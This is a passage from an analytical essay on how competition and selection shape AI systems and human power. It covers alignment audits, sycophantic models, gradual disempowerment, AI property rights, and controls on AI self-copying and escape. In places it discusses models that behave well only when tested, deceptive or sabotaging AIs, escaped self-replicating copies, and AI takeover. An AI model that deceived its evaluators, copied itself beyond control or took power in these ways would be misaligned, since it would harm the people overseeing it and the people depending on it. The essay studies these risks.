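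The protest in August resembles one of Hendrycks's examples, a chatbot so charming that its users can't bear to see it deleted. GPT-4o's users were attached enough to keep it in ChatGPT for about six more months. But the model that came back didn't include the April update, so the protest isn't evidence that people wanted the most extreme flattery. OpenAI also made the decision at every step, so the case looks more like a breeder listening to customers than an AI that people can't switch off.

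The courts were slower to affect Character.AI, which offers AI companions. Starting in 2024, the company faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December, it announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, about 3% of what the company was once worth. The sale was subject to court approval.

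Hanson expects liability to discipline suppliers, and other companies will surely notice what happened to this one. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed to the failure, though, since companies also go bankrupt from overspending or losing customers to rivals. The penalty came about two years after the first suit, during which developers released several generations of models. Bankruptcy is also the problem Hanson's compulsory insurance was meant to solve.

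Character.AI failed as a company, but it says its service will keep running under its new owner, without the accounts and data of users under 18. If so, the lawsuits will have had a clearer effect on who may use these companions than on how the companions behave. The new owner may still profit from keeping people talking.

### Whether rivalry rewards alignment

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thinks competition has mostly made AI safer. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the pressure to release new models gives companies a strong incentive to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model then scores the results.

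According to Rinehart, these scores showed misalignment falling sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved, but xAI was "a different story altogether". He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people usually learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, each correction makes the next one easier, and a company that stops building also stops learning. Rinehart doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue with much more capable models.

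Boudry cites the trend as "domestication working as advertised". The trend is good evidence that developers can select against bad behaviour and that several do. It also contradicts a cruder version of Hendrycks's argument, in which competition makes every company neglect safety.

Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that researchers finally have a measure of alignment to "hill-climb on", meaning that they can keep whatever changes improve the score. But selecting on test scores can also favour models that behave well only when tested, and falling misalignment scores alone can't rule this out.

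The trend also doesn't show that customers paid for the improvement. xAI, the exception Rinehart names, still won classified work from the Pentagon, where its model's speed impressed people. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* has buyers paying more for safety when they would suffer much of the harm from an accident, as the Pentagon would, but Michael praised performance and a choice of suppliers.

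In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a different kind of pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top" and compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition can also cause a race to the bottom.

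Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but he describes the effect as very reliable only when discussing recruits, and says something similar happens "sometimes" with customers. Skilled researchers are scarce and can judge a company's safety work better than most buyers can, so they plausibly have more influence. But if safety spreads mainly because researchers care about it, its spread depends on companies continuing to need human researchers. Hanson's argument relies on customers, who would presumably still be there if AIs did the research.

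Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, though no customer is known to have asked for this. The change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

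In terms of the Price equation, this is a change in transmission rather than selection, because the developer altered the model before anyone chose it. It shows that competition leaves a developer some room for restraint. But the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, so the population of AIs became more dangerous in this respect, though by less than it might have. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone can try to train the missing skill back in, and people who want to attack computers have a reason to prefer the versions that have it.

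### A six-week delay

In his essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

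A day later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its estimate of the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks. He thought this estimate slightly too low, and noted that Anthropic's research would continue during the delay.

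Lifland thought more highly of another Anthropic promise, to wait 14 days before using each new model to improve the abilities of later ones. If Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of rapid progress, the group's model predicts that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A short pause at the right point can therefore delay progress more than a longer one elsewhere.

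The estimate shows how little one company's delay may achieve, but it doesn't show that companies lose business by delaying, because it doesn't measure what Anthropic loses. If research continues, the delay does little good, but for the same reason Anthropic may not fall far behind its rivals and may lose little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public promise.

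Customers and investors have not yet had time to reward or punish the delay. If Anthropic loses business to faster rivals in 2027, other companies will learn that waiting is expensive. If it doesn't, they will have less excuse not to wait. Amodei doesn't seem to expect the market alone to settle this well, because the same essay asks for a law to slow down every leading developer.

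## Whether property and law would protect people in an AI economy

Selection also acts on the companies, states and cultures that use AIs, and it could work against people even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines do those jobs better and more cheaply, institutions that still rely on people will lose ground to those that don't.

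This argument doesn't depend on AI being selfish or deceptive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats the outcome as the default even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. Many economists would answer that people could live well on what they own, even if they weren't useful.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

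In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. People mostly make things for each other. Thousands of strangers help provide a cup of coffee because the drinker can pay for it, and most drinkers can pay because they work. If AI does the work, people lose those wages unless someone redirects the money to them.

Several pressures push companies to automate. Competition encourages them to stop checking AIs' work, as Hendrycks also described. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AIs. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to use AIs instead.

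Wages may give little warning that labour is becoming less important to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised countries, a technological change that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. But it adds that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little capital. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) looks further ahead to an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages then settle at the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. Since computing power keeps growing and the workforce doesn't, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

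States have needed people too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. AI could supply the revenue and the administrators, and eventually the police.

The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in how the country is run. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rentier states are therefore decent evidence that people may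 never gain political influence if the government doesn't need their taxes, but weaker evidence that people would lose influence they already have or go hungry.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects established democracies to be vulnerable too. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". If most people lived on payments from the state, they would have plenty of time to campaign for larger ones, and one group's gain might be another's loss. A government that tolerated this campaigning could fall behind one that restricted protest.

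Customs and ideologies can harm the people who hold them, but they have needed people to survive, so one that destroyed its followers would disappear with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. However, people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating.

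Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state regulates culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains control over what they see and hear. If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever shapes the culture gets more power too. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

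These links are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong they are. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, asked in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the three systems wouldn't reinforce each other for the better, given that they start out fairly good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters who see their position weakening might interrupt it while they still can.

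### Living on capital

Many retired people live well on savings and investments. Hanson's 2023 essay relied on ownership in much the same way. If people own the companies, land and data centres, they receive the income that AI produces, however little their own labour is worth.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that nearly all income will go to owners of capital once machines can fully replace labour. Property rights wouldn't protect everyone in that economy, because many people own little or no capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% have no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small investors can't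 buy into them.

Even if we treat people as a single owner, their share of the world's wealth could fall. Suppose people own 90% of it and their wealth grows by 20% a year, while AIs own 10% and theirs grows by 30%. At the start, people have nine times as much as the AIs. Each year this ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.2/1.3, so the two are equal after

t = ln 9 / ln(1.3/1.2) ≈ 27 years

By then, people are about 150 times as rich as when they started. The table's last column shows how much land they could buy if land prices rose as fast as total wealth.

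| Years | People's share of wealth | People's wealth, compared with the start | Land it would buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 100% |
| 27.5 | 50% | 150 times | 55% |
| 50 | 14% | 9,100 times | 16% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 83 million times | 0.3% |

This result depends on the gap between the 20% and 30% growth rates. If both groups' wealth grew at the same rate, people would keep their 90% share indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that returns will be roughly equal because everyone will have access to about equally good AI investment advice.

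Even with equal returns, though, people's wealth would grow more slowly than AIs' if people spent more of what they earned. Suppose both groups earn 30%, but people spend a third of their returns while AIs reinvest everything. People's wealth then grows by 20% and the AIs' by 30%. People could close the gap by spending a smaller part of their income, which shouldn't be hard for someone who has become 150 times richer. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong largely to those who start rich and save most.

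The AIs also need some wealth to begin with. Davidson doubts that competition would give it to them, since an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. Like Hanson, he expects any wages AIs earn to stay near subsistence, which would leave little to save. A commenter objected that by the same reasoning companies couldn't grow, even though some earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference.

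Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks some wealth would pass to AIs even if their owners didn't intend it. He compares people to the landed aristocracy before the industrial revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics. New industrialists still took much of the new wealth, because investors can't buy a share of every promising business and usually know less about it than the people running it. The original owners' share halves in 69 rounds of growth if newcomers capture 1% of total wealth in each round, and in seven if they capture 10%.

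The comparison is weak in one respect, because industrialists could legally own the factories they built, while AIs can't own anything today. But the law could change, or AIs might evade it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mentions that they could operate through human "puppets" or illegally. It describes a future in which people and AIs build up capital side by side for as long as the AIs respect human property. Inequality among people might stay limited in this economy, but people's combined share of it would gradually vanish.

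### When a smaller share means a poorer life

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people remain wealthy but lose influence over the economy's direction. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. Someone might accept or even welcome losing influence but still fear poverty.

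A falling share of total wealth makes people poorer in absolute terms if they need something scarce that the AIs also want. In the example, people become 9,100 times richer in fifty years, but land becomes about 58,000 times more expensive. They can buy far more of anything machines can make cheaply, but only about a sixth as much land.

How soon this harms people depends on how much of their income they need for land and energy. If they start by spending 5% and those prices rise with total wealth, the same consumption takes about a third of their income after 50 years and all of it after 66. They could delay this by using less, and cheap solar power or more productive farming would also help.

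Trammell and Patel report that natural resources earn only about 5% of global income and that this share shows few signs of rising. They expect it to stay low for a long time, though it could approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. Even a low share could be a concern because, if land keeps earning the same share of a growing economy and nobody can make more land, the rent on an acre rises as fast as the economy.

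People who already own land wouldn't have to rent it, but they would have to pay tax on it. Economists tend to like land taxes because owners can't move their land abroad or produce less of it. But a tax based on market value would rise with the AIs' demand for land, and a family that used its acre only to live on might not be able to pay. The family could then lose its land even if everyone obeyed the law and treated it the same as other landowners.

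Duvenaud describes how the law might be used against such a family. He expects a pleasant and perhaps long early period in which almost everything gets cheaper and people enjoy "luxury apartments" while the machine economy grows around them. After enough growth, some basic resource becomes scarce again. The government or others in the wider economy then start to regard the family's acre as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of simulated minds that seem more deserving.

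He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. He still puts the chance that almost everything he values is destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, though that figure includes faster AI takeovers. Even a rent of 0.3% of such a huge economy would probably keep everyone comfortable if people could spend it on the things they need. People would be safe for as long as the law reserved enough land and energy for them, but those resources would look more and more valuable to everyone else.

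### Whether AIs would defend property

Guive Assadi thinks that AIs would want to protect human property if they had property of their own. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make the seizure legal and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing.

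Assadi's historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A world war and a civil war account for some of this, so we can't tell from the figures how much damage the seizures did by themselves.

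Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also propose property rights for AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law humans and AIs each do best by trying to disable the other first, and that contracts and property would give them a reason to trade instead. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. His own argument is meant to work when people contribute nothing and live entirely on what they own.

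Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that AIs could take property only from those who do no useful work. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today will soon be obsolete. Once a better model replaced it, an AI would own property and produce nothing, just like the humans, so it would have good reason to oppose a rule that only the productive may own things. This argument addresses the weak point in Hanson's comparison with retired people, which is that AIs will never become human themselves.

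This argument is clever, but it works only if AIs care about what happens to them or their savings after they stop being useful. AIs might also upgrade themselves and never become obsolete, as Filan suggested. Assadi asked why people couldn't then be upgraded too. That may be possible for digital copies of human minds, but it is much harder for people with ordinary brains.

Assadi considers three cases in which AIs could take human property without endangering their own. First, a single AI might become so powerful that it had no one to fear. This would require a fast takeoff, and he puts the chance of a takeoff through software improvement alone at 5% to 10%. Second, a group of AIs might coordinate well enough to do without ordinary property law. He doubts this, because even rational parties hide information and find it hard to bind themselves to promises. Third, AIs might agree that only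 AIs' property rights count. He thinks mixed alliances of humans and AIs are at least as natural, and that denying AIs rights would make an alliance against humans more likely.

History supports this last case more strongly than he allows. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and had taken up the farming that Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, but the government took their land and moved them west anyway. Assadi argues that this made other tribes less willing to negotiate and made the wars worse. But white Americans didn't stop investing for fear that they would be next, because they could tell whose property was at risk.

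Gradually shifting wealth away from people may also be easier than outright theft. Trammell and Patel hope that governments could redistribute inherited capital without making people afraid for their property rights in general, because most people see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. If they are right, a government run by AIs could tax idle human owners heavily and leave everyone else confident that their property is safe. Assadi's argument is strongest against a sudden and total seizure. It does not rule out people's share falling to 0.3% through lawful trade, and AIs that own and invest property are what the wealth example requires.

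### Whether everyone would lose power

Davidson accepts that wages may disappear and that states may neglect citizens they don't need, but he denies that this would disempower humanity as a whole. He argues that if AIs own nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if AIs earn a lot, governments can tax their income at more than 50%. He therefore expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI is ten times more likely than all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment.

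His main reason is that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, strong motives to stay in charge and few others to bargain with. He also thinks people could respond as the problem developed, with far better information than they have now.

Kulveit answered in the comments that owning something or holding an office doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend it. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to serve the institution instead of whoever formally leads it. He also rejects the idea that consumers would keep culture on their side by paying for what they like, because culture shapes what they like. He cites as evidence anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people with hardly any money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks.

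The example of the monarchy supports Kulveit less than it seems to, because English kings didn't lose their power quietly, as another commenter pointed out. Parliament's side executed one and overthrew another, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what could happen. That looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrenders elsewhere, than a gradual loss of influence. But the commenter also noted that commoners wrote many of the best books, and some aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to give up power. AIs that produced most of the world's books and films might persuade us in the same way.

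Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about property. Kulveit said that people who live on investments or public payments depend more on the state to protect them. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone were a pensioner, no one would have working relatives to support them.

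One of the paper's co-authors questioned whether leaders would try very hard to keep control. Some might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards. Leaders who refused such bargains could lose to those who accepted, so competition might eliminate caution among leaders too.

Davidson is right that the paper doesn't show how the last few powerful people would lose their position, but everyone else would have reason to worry even if those few kept it. Someone with no shares and no job would have about as little influence in a world run by a few hundred owners as in one run by AIs. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI that replaces labour reduces society's incentive to care about people and entrenches those who already have power.

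Most people's protection would then have to come from politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes company-like legal bodies for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This assumes that votes will still count when the state doesn't need the voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Trammell and Patel suggest that power can also rest on the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread after people's labour has lost its value. They hope that some arrangement could give citizens enough of this power to demand a say without letting them wreck the world. It is hard to see how such an arrangement would survive an automated police force that could predict unrest.

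Even voters who kept their power would find it hard to tax the owners. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes less than a year. A country that shared its wealth generously could quickly become small and weak beside one that didn't, unless governments agreed on a common tax. Trammell and Patel think designing one that lasts may become "the world's most pressing problem".

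## Stopping the selection or accepting its outcome

If selection is going to produce a future that most people today wouldn't want, we can try to stop or steer it, or we can decide the outcome is acceptable. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to stop it. Robin Hanson is closer to accepting the outcome, because he thinks the future was always going to belong to beings whose values differ from ours.

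### Complete control over copying

In the abstract that The Living Library reprinted, Müller and his co-authors propose three kinds of intervention: restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception no longer brings an advantage. They put replication first. Central human control over it must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

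They insist that control be complete because imperfect control would breed resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. They also argue that AIs and people need some of the same resources, so an AI that copies itself efficiently will eventually take something people can't live without. It needn't be clever to do this, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates mammals.

They worry about feral selection but have no objection to evolution in a laboratory. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement in Dutch from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, calls evolution inside a closed "sandbox" an interesting way to find solutions that people would easily miss.

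*Robot Evolution* made a similar proposal for robots several years earlier. It suggested confining their reproduction to one or a few centres, which could cap the number built each day, test every new robot and stop the whole process with a kill switch. Reproduction is much easier to confine for robots because they need a factory, whereas software needs only a suitable computer. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can already copy the model, so fully controlling AI copying would require controlling a large part of the world's computers.

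Defenders may not need to stop the copying completely. Let R be the average number of copies that an escaped AI makes before defenders delete it. If R is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out, after producing an average of R/(1 − R) new copies, which is one if R is 0.5 and nine if R is 0.9. Suppose that one new copy in a thousand is a variant that spreads faster than defenders can delete it. Then about one escape in a thousand leads to such a variant at R = 0.5, and about nine in a thousand do at R = 0.9.

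So leaky control does breed resistance, but the size of the leak and the number of escapes matter a great deal. Smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, according to Quillette, and most of us live tolerably well with diseases that doctors only keep in check. The three authors would reply that no ordinary disease can plan. That is a fair objection, but it concerns intelligence rather than evolution.

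### Measuring when a system can evolve

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask about each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment covers five properties. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a hypothetical but fairly ordinary product.

| Property | What an assessor looks for | An AI sales agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Creates new instances on its own | Starts helper agents for single tasks |
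| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist | Passes its notes to the helpers |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools | Edits its own instructions |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, market results, survival, evasion | The firm keeps the version that sells most |
| Access | Browsers, cloud services, robots, office systems | Uses the web and email |

The sales agent has all five properties to some degree, although nobody would call it feral. The checklist will cover many products unless it sets a threshold for each property, and Rana and Singh give no numbers.

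Their rules for releasing a system are more useful. An agent couldn't obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Agents would run in isolated environments, with independent logs of risky actions, and would have to pass shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance. The sales agent could comply with all this at moderate cost. Most of these rules are yes-or-no, so inspectors could apply them without first agreeing on how to measure evolvability.

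Rana and Singh would also make developers of high-impact agents keep records of ancestry, covering prompts, memories, tools, reward models and mergers between models. Criminals won't keep such records, but where records exist, inspectors who caught one version hiding its mistakes could trace its relatives, which may share the fault.

None of these rules stops people from choosing bad agents. A firm could replace a strict agent with one that breaks the law when nobody is looking, and still comply by signing it, logging it and keeping it in a sandbox. The rules therefore leave Hendrycks's worry about side-constraints unresolved. To address it, governments would have to change which choices are profitable, for example with liability rules like Hanson's.

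*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a stranger way to change which AIs selection favours. Parents' AI devices would pass their algorithms on to their children's devices, so an AI would spread only as its human family did. Selection would then favour AIs that help people have more children, which isn't the same as helping them live well. And because a human generation takes decades, while a company can copy a popular model in an afternoon, the link between family and AI would matter only if somebody prevented other kinds of copying. That would again require central control.

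### When competition would stop steering history

The philosophers' and biologists' proposals concern AI, while Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* asks more generally what could stop competition from steering history. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen".

His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody chose this for humanity, and Stone Age technology would not have allowed anyone to.

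Competition that people set up on purpose doesn't make a future evolutionary, so a chosen future could still have markets and elections. Nor does a compromise that leaves everybody slightly dissatisfied. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government:** it could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong multilateral coordination:** many actors, such as states, could achieve the same by agreement.
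- **Strong defensive advantage:** communities could safely ignore their competitors. Farmers couldn't threaten the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, for instance, until they had ships that could get there.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

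Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones fail, should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. Assadi adds that these figures assume humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AIs first. If there is a 20% chance that it does, the 12.5% falls to 10%.

The inequality depends on an assumption that may be false, because competition without any of the three conditions might still lead to a future people like. Tyler Cowen expects AIs to evolve to please us, at least for a time, and if that lasted long enough, we might get a future we would have chosen anyway. But the formula still supports Assadi's modest conclusion that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident about several difficult questions.

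People might dismiss the idea that selection limits our choices, because the modern world seems full of choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, though Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He suggests that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to weed out such practices, and that selection may catch up if progress slows. Selection among AI systems might not need to wait for that, because a population that turns over every few months can adapt even while technology is changing quickly.

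AI could also help people stop the drift. Assadi notes that an advanced AI needn't age or die, could protect a detailed record of its values against errors, and could return to an earlier state if its goals had shifted. If such AIs enforced the rules, the values of whoever set their goals might last indefinitely. He would count this as humanity choosing its future even if only "some group of humans" chose, which stretches the meaning of "humanity".

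The main difficulty with stopping selection is that the dependable ways to end competition seem to require a power close to Bostrom's singleton. A world government could end competition only if it could stop every state, company and individual that would profit from breaking the rules, and a treaty would need much the same reach. Defensive advantage does not require such power, but nobody can legislate for it, because it depends on what technology makes possible. It may also protect less than it seems to, since a country that kept its economy in human hands could be safe from invasion and still lose its investors.

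### Hanson's fears about world government

*Will World Government Rot?* (Hanson, 2021) lists the benefits of world government as wider trade, common standards, fewer wars and better handling of global problems such as climate change. It also describes two familiar dangers. Without outside rivals, rulers can suppress dissent and entrench themselves, and one bad decision could destroy everybody.

He adds a third danger, which he calls rot. Programmers keep patching large software systems until every part depends on every other, and eventually they have to discard the system and start again. Legal codes also become tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many firms and whole biospheres keep renewing themselves because something new can replace whatever decays, but a world government would have nothing to replace it.

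These are analogies, and Hanson presents rot as a question to investigate. His examples also suggest a partial answer. A biosphere has no outside competitor either, but competition within it keeps renewing it. If a world body did one job, such as preventing AIs from copying themselves, and left firms and nations to compete over everything else, it might rot without causing civilization to collapse. Hanson asks whether keeping such systems simple and modular would be enough.

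Competent world government worries him too. He invented futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at blocking rivals while its culture drifted towards extinction.

*Dangers of Competent Governance* gives the reasoning. Hanson suspects that past societies stayed adaptive, in the biologist's sense, partly because their governments were too weak to suppress competition. Stronger governance would reduce competition between cultures, and so weaken selection against failing ones. Hanson therefore fears what will accumulate if selection stops, which is almost the reverse of Hendrycks's fear of what selection will remove.

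The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state would have no freer neighbour for its people to compare it with, and that it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. He suggests that stagnation might even make it more stable.

This weakens the precautionary argument that Müller and colleagues made for regulating at once, because a permanent world tyranny would also be an irreversible disaster. If we have to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, we have to do so for regulating as well as for not regulating. This favours measures that put less power in one place, though it isn't an argument for doing nothing.

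### Whether treaties are enough

Assadi gives several examples of people who solved a shared problem without an overlord. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, governments agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

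Copying an AI is harder to police than fishing. A fisher who finds another boat at his spot knows at once who has cheated him, but a file can move between computers without anyone noticing. Running advanced AI on a large scale is easier to detect because it takes data centres, chips and a lot of electricity. A treaty could therefore cover big operators fairly well but miss small ones.

Governments would also need a reason to keep their promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build a bomb. A similar AI agency could offer access to good models. Assadi also mentions a proposal for climate treaties in which countries deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. Deposits would work for AI only if they were worth more than the advantage gained by cheating, which could be enormous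 if it meant a decisive lead.

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce their agreement. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't sabotaged the robot. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear inspection code that looked innocent but gave the wrong answer. The winning program behaved properly in tests, then let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads. Neural networks are much harder to read than that program.

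In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes races that every participant would prefer to avoid from contests in which some participants want exactly what competition rewards. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, so they have grounds for a treaty. The other kind of competitor, which Carlsmith calls a "locust", wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A locust has no reason to sign a treaty because it likes the race.

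Carlsmith's first group includes the scramble for space that Hanson described in 1998. This fits the early colonists, many of whom would rather go slower. But after many generations of selection, the colonists at the front will mostly be descendants of those who hurried, and their values may have changed to match. Selection can turn a problem that agreement would solve into one that only force can solve. The same could happen with AI. Most developers today would probably accept a limit if their rivals did too, but an AI that had evolved to copy itself would not. This is a good reason to make agreements early.

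A treaty against self-copying AI, with inspections of large data centres, would partly avoid the dilemma because it wouldn't need a world government. A body with strong powers over one activity and none over taxes, speech or ordinary trade is a long way from a singleton. Assadi points out that the line between one state and several is blurred anyway. For example, it isn't clear which the United States was under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). The treaty would reduce the number of escapes and slow the spread of escaped copies. It wouldn't provide the complete control that Müller and colleagues ask for, and companies could still select among the AIs they sell.

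### The case for accepting the outcome

Hanson's April 2023 argument for acceptance starts with human culture, not AI. Human cultures can differ widely, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed a great deal, at a rate that roughly followed technology and the economy. Hanson expects that rate to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring as much change as five hundred years would now. Our descendants would soon have values that seem alien to us, and some of us might still be around, but with much less power.

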